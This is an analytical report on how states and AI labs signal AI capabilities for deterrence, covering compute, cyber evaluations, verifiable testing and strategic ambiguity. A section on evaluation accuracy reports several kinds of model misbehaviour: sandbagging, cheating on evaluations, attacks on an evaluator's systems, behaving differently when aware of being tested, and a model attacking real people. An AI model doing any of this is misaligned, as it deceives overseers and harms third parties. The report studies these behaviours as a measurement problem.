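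However, a purchase that the holder would have made anyway says little about its purpose. Suppose a rival starts with a 30% belief that a government plans to use its companies' data centers for an autonomous military system. If the data centers would exist with a probability of 95% given such a plan, and 90% without it, seeing them should raise the rival's belief only to

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

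Other governments may not think about a military use at all, as seems to have happened with Belgium's ability to build a bomb.

A state could send a clearer signal by keeping a block of government chips idle for emergencies. This would show that the chips had a purpose besides business, and it would shorten the conversion time because the state would not have to displace customers. But it would be expensive. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so $26 billion of idle servers would lose about $6 billion of their value in the first year, not counting lost rent. An idle reserve would also worry rivals more than a busy commercial site would. And it would still give them no evidence about the model, since a rich state that was bluffing could afford the same reserve.

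### Rented compute

AI labs often use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a rival that counted only the chips these labs own would badly underestimate their compute. Counting the chips they use is harder, because cloud companies often keep their contracts secret. Epoch AI's 90% range for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 842,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

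Renting compute can also give a rival less warning. Anthropic gained the use of Colossus 1 by signing a contract, and satellite images of the Memphis site would have shown the same buildings before and after. A holder with enough money could add a lot of capacity this way without building anything, if someone had chips to spare.

Rented compute is less dependable in a crisis, though, because the owner or its government can cut off access. This matters most when the chips are abroad. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A country that rented American data centers could use them as part of a latent capability against a third country, as long as Washington agreed, but they would add up to a very weak threat against the United States.

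### Exaggerated and hidden holdings

Future compute is easier to exaggerate than present compute. Quartz reported that OpenAI's Stargate program had reached about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, several times what any single site can draw today. A reporter for The Information who toured construction sites found that many of the multi-gigawatt projects in the news won't reach full power for years. Plans can also slip. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to become the largest in Epoch AI's ranking, with 2,263 MW in 2028, but construction of its second phase paused in January 2025. Rivals should therefore give most weight to cooling equipment that is already installed.

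Even that equipment doesn't prove that there are chips inside. A bluffer that built the site but left out the servers and networking would save about two thirds of the cost, based on Epoch AI's figures. But an empty building gives off little heat, so thermal images could expose the bluff. Chip makers' sales and the site's electricity use would also be hard to reconcile with a claim that the chips were there.

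Hiding compute is more practical, especially in small amounts. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary sites too small or obscure for the group to have found, particularly those under 100 MW. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

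A holder that mainly wants to run agents could spread them over many such sites. In Epoch AI's token estimates, each rack of 72 chips runs its own copy of the model, so the racks can be in different places. A 50 MW site full of GB200 chips could run about 1.2 million agents on Kimi K2.6, at 50 per chip, and would still be well below the size that outsiders find easily.

Chips can also go untracked on the way to a data center. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China. At Epoch AI's usual price for servers and networking, $3 billion would buy about 115 MW of computing, or two thirds of the Horinger site. The actual capacity is probably smaller if smugglers charge a premium.

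Hidden compute does not deter a rival. A holder that reveals its hidden sites in a crisis may be believed, but it also shows the rival where to strike. A holder that has already disclosed all its compute can't easily prove that it has no more, so the rival may keep preparing for data centers that don't exist.

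## Capability assessments and who can vouch for them

A capability assessment directly measures what a model can do, whereas chips and buildings reveal little about this. The evaluator gives the model tasks, tools and a limit on how much text it may process, then counts how often the model succeeds. The score depends heavily on those conditions, so a rival needs to know them as well as the score.

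It also matters who ran the test. A developer's own results are only as believable as the developer. Results from selected partners are somewhat more credible, and those from a government institute are more credible still because it isn't selling the model. The most convincing evaluator would be one that the rival trusts. China had no such evaluator for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic refused China access while the US government was already testing the model, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

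### The British tests of Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tested the model and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. On the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

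Each of those tasks tests a single skill. To test whole attacks, AISI built simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

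Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result says little about its skill with industrial controls. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports better results:

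| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement on The Last Ones alone could be luck. The gain on both ranges makes a real improvement more likely.

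Both ranges were easier than a well-defended network because the model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organizations, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A rival state with professional defenders on its most important networks therefore learns less from these results than a small company does.

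### Seven months ahead of trend

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence. The group combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. That suggests Anthropic led OpenAI by roughly four months. An estimate in months gives a rival some idea of how long the holder's advantage will last.

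The index isn't fully independent of Anthropic, because some of the scores came from the company. One of the biggest jumps was on Anthropic's own benchmark, which tests whether a model can exploit smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain).

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI considered the evidence of a large advance in that skill clear. It was less sure about an advance in finding flaws. There was no good benchmark for that, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organizations had disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners free use of the model, and organizations that search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the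 flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE has some interest in making this claim because it has its own AI tool for finding flaws, and recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

An evaluator would have to give an older model the same budget on the same code to separate the newer model's skill from the effect of extra spending. Anthropic's Firefox test did something like this for exploits, but Epoch AI found no comparable public evidence for finding flaws.

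Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that this was partly because some testers had an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a stronger one. A rival that read only AISI's first report would have underestimated the model the partners were using.

The other reason is that many tests had become too easy, as AISI's time horizon estimates show. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. Those results can't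 show whether a model could also complete tasks that take experts weeks.

### What the partners reported

Epoch AI collected statements from several companies that had access to Mythos Preview and praised it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

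XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, was more critical. The Decoder reports that XBOW's ten experts found the model excellent at reading code, missing 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. It was weaker at judgment, such as deciding which commands were safe to run. XBOW also found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well or better for less money.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, was the least impressed. He describes his experience in his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). He accepted an offer of access to the model but never received it, so someone else scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, three were false alarms, and one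 was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

Curl was an unusually hard test, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The next release still fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of which had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). In October, Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for 22 more, including a rare high-severity one. The Mythos scan therefore missed at least one old flaw, though a single scan can't show whether the model would have found it with more attempts.

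This testimony is more useful to a rival than unanimous praise, because Anthropic did not control what the witnesses said, at least by then, and several named specific weaknesses. The critics mostly questioned how much better the model was than cheaper ones, and none suggested that it was a fake.

### Scores that are too low or too high

An evaluator can easily underestimate a model. AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. On the ranges, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A state planning an important operation could use many more tokens and build better tools for the model.

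A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, reports that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A developer can also keep a score down by submitting an older version of the model. A holder that wants to deter rivals has little reason to lower its score, but one that fears regulation might.

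Cheating can make a score too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own systems. AISI checks its records by hand and believes that no cheating inflated its published results, but it can't rule out cheating it failed to notice. It also says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

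Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that a model could use this suspicion to appear less capable or more cooperative than it is. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from automated audits, the model's awareness of being tested seemed to shape one of its choices, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how the model's behavior changed as a result.

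A small experiment suggests that a model's behavior can change a lot when it is told it is being tested. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it measured honesty rather than ability. But a model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested could, in principle, also perform worse.

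Suspecting that a test is simulated can also make a model more aggressive. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). A high score in a simulation may therefore include attacks that the model would refuse to make if it believed the targets were real. However, Mythos 5 often attacked even when it acknowledged, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

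One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setting that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Evaluators in China will need similar methods. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

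For a rival deciding whether to provoke the holder, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it could lead the rival into a conflict it would otherwise have avoided. If scores on a thorough test are still rising when testers reach the spending limit, the rival should treat the result as a minimum.

### Why believe an ally's evaluator?

AISI is part of the government of Britain, a close American ally, and the AI evaluation agreements it announced in May and June 2026 were with Australia and Germany. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether AISI would expose an American bluff, since Britain gains if its adversaries fear American technology. AISI also depends on developers for early access to their models, so it has some reason not to embarrass them.

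The effect of such doubts can be large. Suppose a rival starts with a 30% belief that the holder is capable, and that an evaluator would always endorse a capable holder. If the rival thinks the evaluator would also endorse one bluffer in five, out of loyalty or because the bluffer fooled it, an endorsement should raise the rival's belief to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68.

If the evaluator would endorse only one bluffer in 50, the belief should rise to about 0.96.

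There are also good reasons to believe AISI. It uses its results to advise British organizations on security, and they would waste money if it exaggerated. It discloses the limits of its tests and has reported embarrassing facts about itself. For example, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains how it paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident with real people. Developers often release a model, or one just as good, within months, and outsiders can then check whether the earlier scores were plausible. AISI could make its results easier to believe by sharing some of its tests with the rival, which could repeat them on models already on sale.

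### Tests that both sides can trust

The rival's doubts would be smaller if it helped to write the test. The two sides could do this as follows:

1. The rival writes tasks in secret and publishes a hash of them, so that it can't change them later.
2. The holder publishes a hash of its model, so that it can't train the model on the tasks once it has seen them.
3. The rival reveals the tasks, and both sides try them on a public model to confirm that they are solvable and hard enough.
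4. The holder runs its own model on the tasks within a fixed time, and both sides score the answers.

Even then, the rival can't tell whether the answers came from that model, another model or human experts. To find out, it needs secure hardware or a cryptographic proof.

#### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software is running there, which is known as attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design a test for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

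1. The sealed area starts up with software that anyone can inspect, and the chip signs a statement confirming this.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
3. The test runs inside the sealed area, so the auditor never sees the model and the developer never sees the questions.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score, and the sealed software publishes it in a public log.

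Their prototype worked, but only with a compressed version of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. At that speed, a 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's ranges would take about 21 months. Much of the slowdown came from using general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expected secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

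Rival states have a harder time trusting the chip maker. The prototype relied on Amazon's hardware, and China has little reason to trust an American company's signature on an American model's score. The two sides could repeat the test on chips from several makers, but a flaw in any one of them could then expose the model. The holder may also have the machine in its own building, and a state trying to fake a result would be able to mount a sophisticated physical attack on it. NVIDIA does not claim that the secure mode of its H100 chip withstands such attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a web page by the company noze.

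#### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the rival doesn't have to trust any hardware but its own. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains the method. The holder publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It then runs the model on an agreed test and generates a proof that a model matching the commitment achieved the score. The rival checks the proof on its own computer without seeing the weights.

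These proofs used to be very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method for proving how well a committed model performs on public test text. The method took 16 to 131 seconds per 512 tokens for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

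Two larger systems appeared in late 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described the other system and compared the two. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's overhead.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
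| Overhead compared with running the model normally | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text per proof | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What one proof covers | one token, by default | a whole reply |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

FlashProve may already be good enough for a short test with one-word answers. It works on fairly large models, and a state could easily supply the extra computing power. Anthropic's authorship matters less than it might seem, because the code is public and a rival could write its own program to check the proofs.

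Neither system is ready for an attack that lasts for hours. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving a 100-million-token attempt would cost an affordable $1,600 or so and take one graphics chip 26 days. But it would require about 24,000 4,096-token proofs, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 are enough to reveal the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but an agent in the middle of an attack has to keep track of far more than 1,024 tokens.

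Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes its answers slightly. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of one model picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. This matters little for deterrence, since the holder could deploy the version that was scored.

A proof that the model generated a whole reply would rule out hidden human help, which mathematical proofs and software flaws cannot do. The rival could set up a simulated network on its own servers, let the holder's model attack it from outside, and demand a proof that the committed model had generated every command. The rival would not have to trust the holder, the holder's allies or any chip maker, but it would see every step of the attack.

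## Deliberate ambiguity about what one has

Tests and demonstrations work only if the holder shows the rival something. A holder that would rather show nothing can use deliberate ambiguity, a policy of neither confirming nor denying a capability so that rivals stay unsure whether it exists.

A holder that keeps its capability secret, by contrast, wants the rival to suspect nothing, and a rival that suspects nothing has no reason to hold back. In the 1980s Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured Iraqi records, Israeli intelligence heard nothing about the enrichment program until 1989, so the program could not have deterred Israel before then. Ambiguity also differs from bluffing, because a bluffer makes a false claim that a rival may expose, while an ambiguous holder makes no claim. Ordinary silence has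 some other purpose, such as protecting trade secrets, and any doubt it causes is a side effect. A rival often can't tell ordinary silence from deliberate ambiguity.

A state can also be ambiguous about what it would do. Sagan (2000) examines an American doctrine of "calculated ambiguity", which was meant to keep enemies who knew the United States had nuclear weapons unsure how it would respond to a chemical or biological attack.

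### How much suspicion is enough

Suppose a rival is considering an attack or some other provocation. It gains G if the holder lacks the capability and suffers a net loss of L if the holder has it and responds. If *p* is the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the capability exists, the rival expects to gain (1 − p) × G − p × L. This is negative, and the rival holds back, when

p > G / (G + L).

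With G = 10 and L = 90, a suspicion of just over 10% is enough to deter the rival. With L = 10, the rival has to think the capability probably exists. Ambiguity therefore works only if the harm the rival fears is much greater than the prize.

The formula assumes that a capable holder would certainly respond. If the chance of a response is only 0.6, the two thresholds rise to about 17% and 83%.

Nuclear weapons easily meet the condition, since few prizes are worth losing a city. Autonomous AI meets it less often. The British tests of Mythos Preview left open whether the model could break into well-defended networks, and a government can repair a power grid or disconnect important systems. For a great power that badly wants a piece of territory, the prize and the expected damage might be about equal, so a vague suspicion would not stop it. A country with weak defenses would expect more damage.

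Ambiguity is not necessarily better at deterring minor provocations than major ones. The prize is smaller, but the holder is also less likely to respond. If both the prize and the chance of a response are ten times smaller, the threshold for deterrence hardly changes.

A rival might instead fear a system powerful enough to give its owner lasting dominance. With L = 990, a suspicion of 1% would be enough to deter the rival. But the rival would also have a reason to attack before the system was ready, which the formula leaves out.

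### Why armed and unarmed states both stay silent

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) accounts for the danger of leaving an armed opponent alone. In its model, a big power faces a small one that may have an advanced weapon. The small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. The small power's leader may be normal or "crazy", for example someone who might share the weapon with terrorists.

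Let W be the big power's expected loss from leaving an armed opponent alone. The model assumes that an attack removes this danger, so the threshold becomes

p > G / (G + L − W).

Suppose W is 20 for a normal leader and 120 for a crazy one, and that one armed leader in ten is crazy. The average is then 30. Three big powers with different appetites for war would behave as follows if they saw a 50% chance that the small power was armed:

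| Big power | G | L | Suspicion needed to deter | Decision at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious opportunist | 10 | 90 | 14% | holds back |
| Bold opportunist | 40 | 60 | 57% | attacks |
| Hawk | 80 | 20 | none is enough | attacks |

Under ambiguity, the cautious opportunist holds back even if the small power is unarmed, so ambiguity protects unarmed states. The bold opportunist attacks even if the small power is armed, which is a mistake because it would lose 60 by attacking and only 30 by waiting. Ambiguity therefore hurts armed states that could have deterred a bold opportunist by proving their strength. The model also includes hawks, which attack regardless of what they know, and doves, which would not attack even an unarmed state.

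An unarmed state stays silent because admitting its weakness would invite both opportunists to attack. An armed state also stays silent, although the theory of disclosure suggests that strong actors will prove their strength, because the big power may take an open display as a sign that the leader is crazy. A crazy leader values having the weapon in peacetime more than a normal one does, and so gains more from scaring off an attack. If the big power decided the leader was crazy, it would expect to lose 120 by waiting, more than any of the three would lose by attacking.

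Silence and disclosure are both possible outcomes, depending on what each side expects of the other. If everyone expects armed states to let inspectors in, a refusal reveals weakness, so armed states have good reason to disclose. If the big power had less to fear from a crazy leader, so that waiting was never worse than attacking, disclosure would be the only possible outcome.

Baliga and Sjöström conclude that inspections can cause weapons to spread. A small power has a strong incentive to build the weapon if it can't hide its weakness, but may not bother if the big power is unsure whether it is armed. This holds only when weapons are moderately expensive. If they cost too much, the small power won't build them either way, and if they are cheap, it will probably build them despite the ambiguity. Ambiguity also protects a small power only if some states really build the weapon, because otherwise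 the big power would have no reason to suspect that it is armed.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. An agreement that forced every country to reveal its autonomous systems would show which countries had none, and some of those might then hurry to build one.

A state may also face one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would attack preemptively if it were becoming strong. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, Hummel (2015) found that ambiguity can then be the best policy, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. An AI company may similarly face competitors ready to take its staff and customers if it looks weak and a government ready to restrict it if it looks too strong.

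### Israel's bomb leaves little doubt

Israel is the best-known example of deliberate ambiguity, but it first tried to keep its nuclear program secret. In early 1960 American diplomats in an Israeli helicopter noticed a construction site in the Negev desert, and their escort told them it was a textile factory. Within months, American intelligence worked out that it was the Dimona nuclear complex. *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program confronts a new reality* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent, recounts how Israeli officials later walled off the elevator to a secret underground plant before American inspectors arrived.

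Since then Israel has neither confirmed nor denied having the bomb. Its standard wording, as Arms Control Wonk's *Israel’s bomb* notes, is that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the region. In 2006, however, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert in effect confirmed that Israel had them. Officials now use "textile factory" as a joke, as Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu did in a July 2026 speech.

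Few governments doubt that Israel has nuclear weapons. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann does not count Israel as a case of deterrence by doubt after 1967, because other countries have long treated it as a nuclear power. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports that American researchers estimate the size of the arsenal and consider it stable.

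Israel's policy is therefore poor evidence that uncertainty deters. Its main benefits are political. Admitting that it has nuclear weapons might trigger American sanctions or limits on arms sales, and would make it harder for the United States to oppose other countries' nuclear programs. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an admission might also push other countries in the region to build bombs. As long as Israel stays silent, other governments can know about its weapons without having to respond.

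This arrangement depends on American cooperation, and some members of Congress want to end it. Representative Joaquin Castro argues that the United States is fighting a war against Iran alongside Israel without knowing what would lead Israel to use its weapons. At a hearing in June 2026, he pressed Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who replied, "I think most of the world assesses that they do".

The policy has not prevented every attack. Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel in 1973, about six years after Israel is thought to have assembled its first bomb. Greater openness might not have helped, since Argentina tried to seize the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 even though Britain had declared its nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann argues that such failures happen because it is hard to convince anyone that a country would use nuclear weapons unless its situation was dire.

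### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Doubt about Iraq was more genuine. Before the ground war to free Kuwait in 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops. Colin Powell, the top American military officer, later wrote that Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions had been "hanging like a specter over the desert". Iraq had started a crash program after invading Kuwait and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991.

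The coalition attacked anyway and freed Kuwait in four days. The doubt worried its commanders but did not stop them, as the formula would predict if the prize was large and they thought an Iraqi bomb unlikely. The Washington Institute's *Understanding Saddam* says Saddam believed that his weapons of mass destruction had deterred the Americans from going on to Baghdad. Even if he was right, this would not show that ambiguity works, because Iraq did have chemical weapons.

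By 2003 Iraq had no such weapons, but the United States invaded partly because many officials believed it did. Scholars dispute how much this belief mattered, and *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides them into two schools. The security school thinks the main motive was fear of Iraqi weapons combined with links to terrorists, while the hegemony school thinks it was a desire to preserve and extend American dominance.

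If the security school is right, American leaders saw Saddam as the "crazy" type in Baliga and Sjöström's model and thought waiting would be worse than fighting, so greater suspicion strengthened the case for war. If the hegemony school is right, the United States was closer to the model's hawk, and Iraq could not have prevented the invasion by proving it was unarmed.

### Did Saddam want the doubt?

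Baliga and Sjöström open their paper with Saddam as an example of a leader who used ambiguity to deter. Saddam himself supplied some of the evidence for this view. Battle (2009), in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*, published records of 20 formal interviews and at least five casual conversations after his capture. In one from June 2004, he said that the threat from Iran was the major reason he had kept United Nations inspectors out. According to the FBI agent's summary, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, Saddam worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react.

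Later research has undermined this account. In *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, Helfont (2023) reports that scholars have found no sign of a "deterrence by doubt" strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records. The Iraqi general who coined the phrase withdrew it, saying that Western media reports had influenced him. In the late 1990s Saddam told his leadership in a closed meeting that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw", and his government had been telling the world much the same for years.

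Several other explanations fit the records better. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed weapons without documenting it, so it could not easily prove later that they were gone. Inspectors also wanted access to the agency that had hidden the weapons. That agency protected Saddam from coups, and the United States, which had links to the inspectors, was trying to overthrow him. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how admitting more about past programs and continuing to deny everything both made other countries less likely to lift sanctions. *Sanctions with Inspectors* likewise finds that Iraqi officials tried to admit only what they thought their opponents already knew, because they feared new admissions would bring more punishment.

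These records deserve more weight than what Saddam told an interrogator, because his officials made them at the time for their own use. They don't completely rule out a private motive. The CIA's postwar investigation concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that Iraq's strategy was Saddam's alone, and that he wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. But that goal would have given him a reason to convince the world he was disarmed, since disarmament was the condition for lifting sanctions.

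Iraq is therefore better evidence about unwanted doubt than about a deliberate policy of ambiguity. Once inspectors had caught it lying, they and American intelligence analysts distrusted everything it said. Helfont gives an example from early 2003, when Powell, by then secretary of state, presented intercepted messages to the United Nations in which Iraqi officials ordered a site cleaned before an inspection. Powell took the messages as proof of a cover-up, but the officials were worried that inspectors would find traces of a program that had ended long before.

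### Doubt about models inside AI labs

AI developers create doubt without trying to, because outsiders can't see their internal models. Every leading lab probably has a model stronger than the one it sells, and rivals assume so. They don't know how much stronger it is, what it can do, or whether anyone has prepared it for an attack, whereas nuclear ambiguity is about whether a country has a bomb at all.

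Past gaps between internal and public models give rivals a rough idea, but an average says little about the extremes. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that a lab's hidden model is only slightly better than its public one, in which case a provocation would gain the government 10. It sees a 20% chance that the model is far better, in which case it would lose 90. Its expected result is

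0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10,

so it holds back. Lower the second chance to 5% and it expects to gain 5, so it goes ahead. The possibility of an exceptional model provides all of the deterrence, and the lab doesn't have to say anything to create it.

Staying ambiguous about a held-back AI capability takes little effort and reveals nothing about how the model works. It also spares other governments from responding to an open challenge, as Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons does. A state could use ambiguity to protect a system that is powerful but easy to counter once a rival knows what to look for.

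The main danger is that the holder can't control how much the rival suspects. National security officials may prepare for the worst case, and an ambiguous holder has given them no evidence against it. A lab that deletes old files before an audit, for example, might look as guilty as the Iraqi officials did. If the rival concludes that waiting is worse than fighting, more doubt makes an attack more likely. The holder would then want to prove that it had less than the rival feared, which is very hard because software is easy to copy and hide.

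Companies also find it hard to stay ambiguous, because investors and customers reward them for announcing what they have. Laws may force them to say more. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how they use their internal models, and a public report would remove some of the ambiguity. A confidential report to a regulator would preserve it, but more people could then leak the information.

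Employees are probably the biggest risk. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills for the November 2026 report on the dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI over their strongest models. Suppose 500 people know what a hidden model can do, and each has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

in the first year and about 78% over three years.

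A leak does the most damage to an actor that lacks the capability others suspect it has. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper details of Israel's nuclear program. Israel kept its weapons and still did not officially acknowledge them. By contrast, if an employee revealed that a lab's rumored model was no better than its public one, the lab would lose whatever deterrence the rumor had provided.

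## What a signal gives away

A holder that stays ambiguous about its AI system gives rivals almost nothing to study. Most other signals may reveal something that helps a rival reproduce the capability or defend against it. This leakage makes up most of the disclosure cost *k* in the earlier model of proof and silence.

### What can escape

Leakage can take five forms:

- Rivals learn that something is possible. A lab that was unsure whether AI could do a task can now invest in it with more confidence.
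- Rivals pick up hints of the method. As ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* notes, Anthropic said that some of Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements and not from deliberate training. Competitors could conclude that a better general model might be enough.
- Outsiders gain access to the model's outputs. They can study how it solves problems, use it for their own work, or train another model on its answers.
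- Outsiders obtain the model itself, meaning its weights. They can then run it on their own chips and remove its safeguards, and the holder has no way to take it back.
- Rivals learn how to prepare countermeasures. They can fix a software flaw once someone describes it, or plan a strike on a data center once they know where it is.

In his 1953 article *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that secret about the atomic bomb. American secrecy could still delay a Soviet bomb and make it less efficient, but it could no longer keep the Soviets from wanting one. Brodie also thought that a rival who already knows about a weapon will learn little more of value without blueprints, an account of how researchers solved their problems, or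 the weapon itself.

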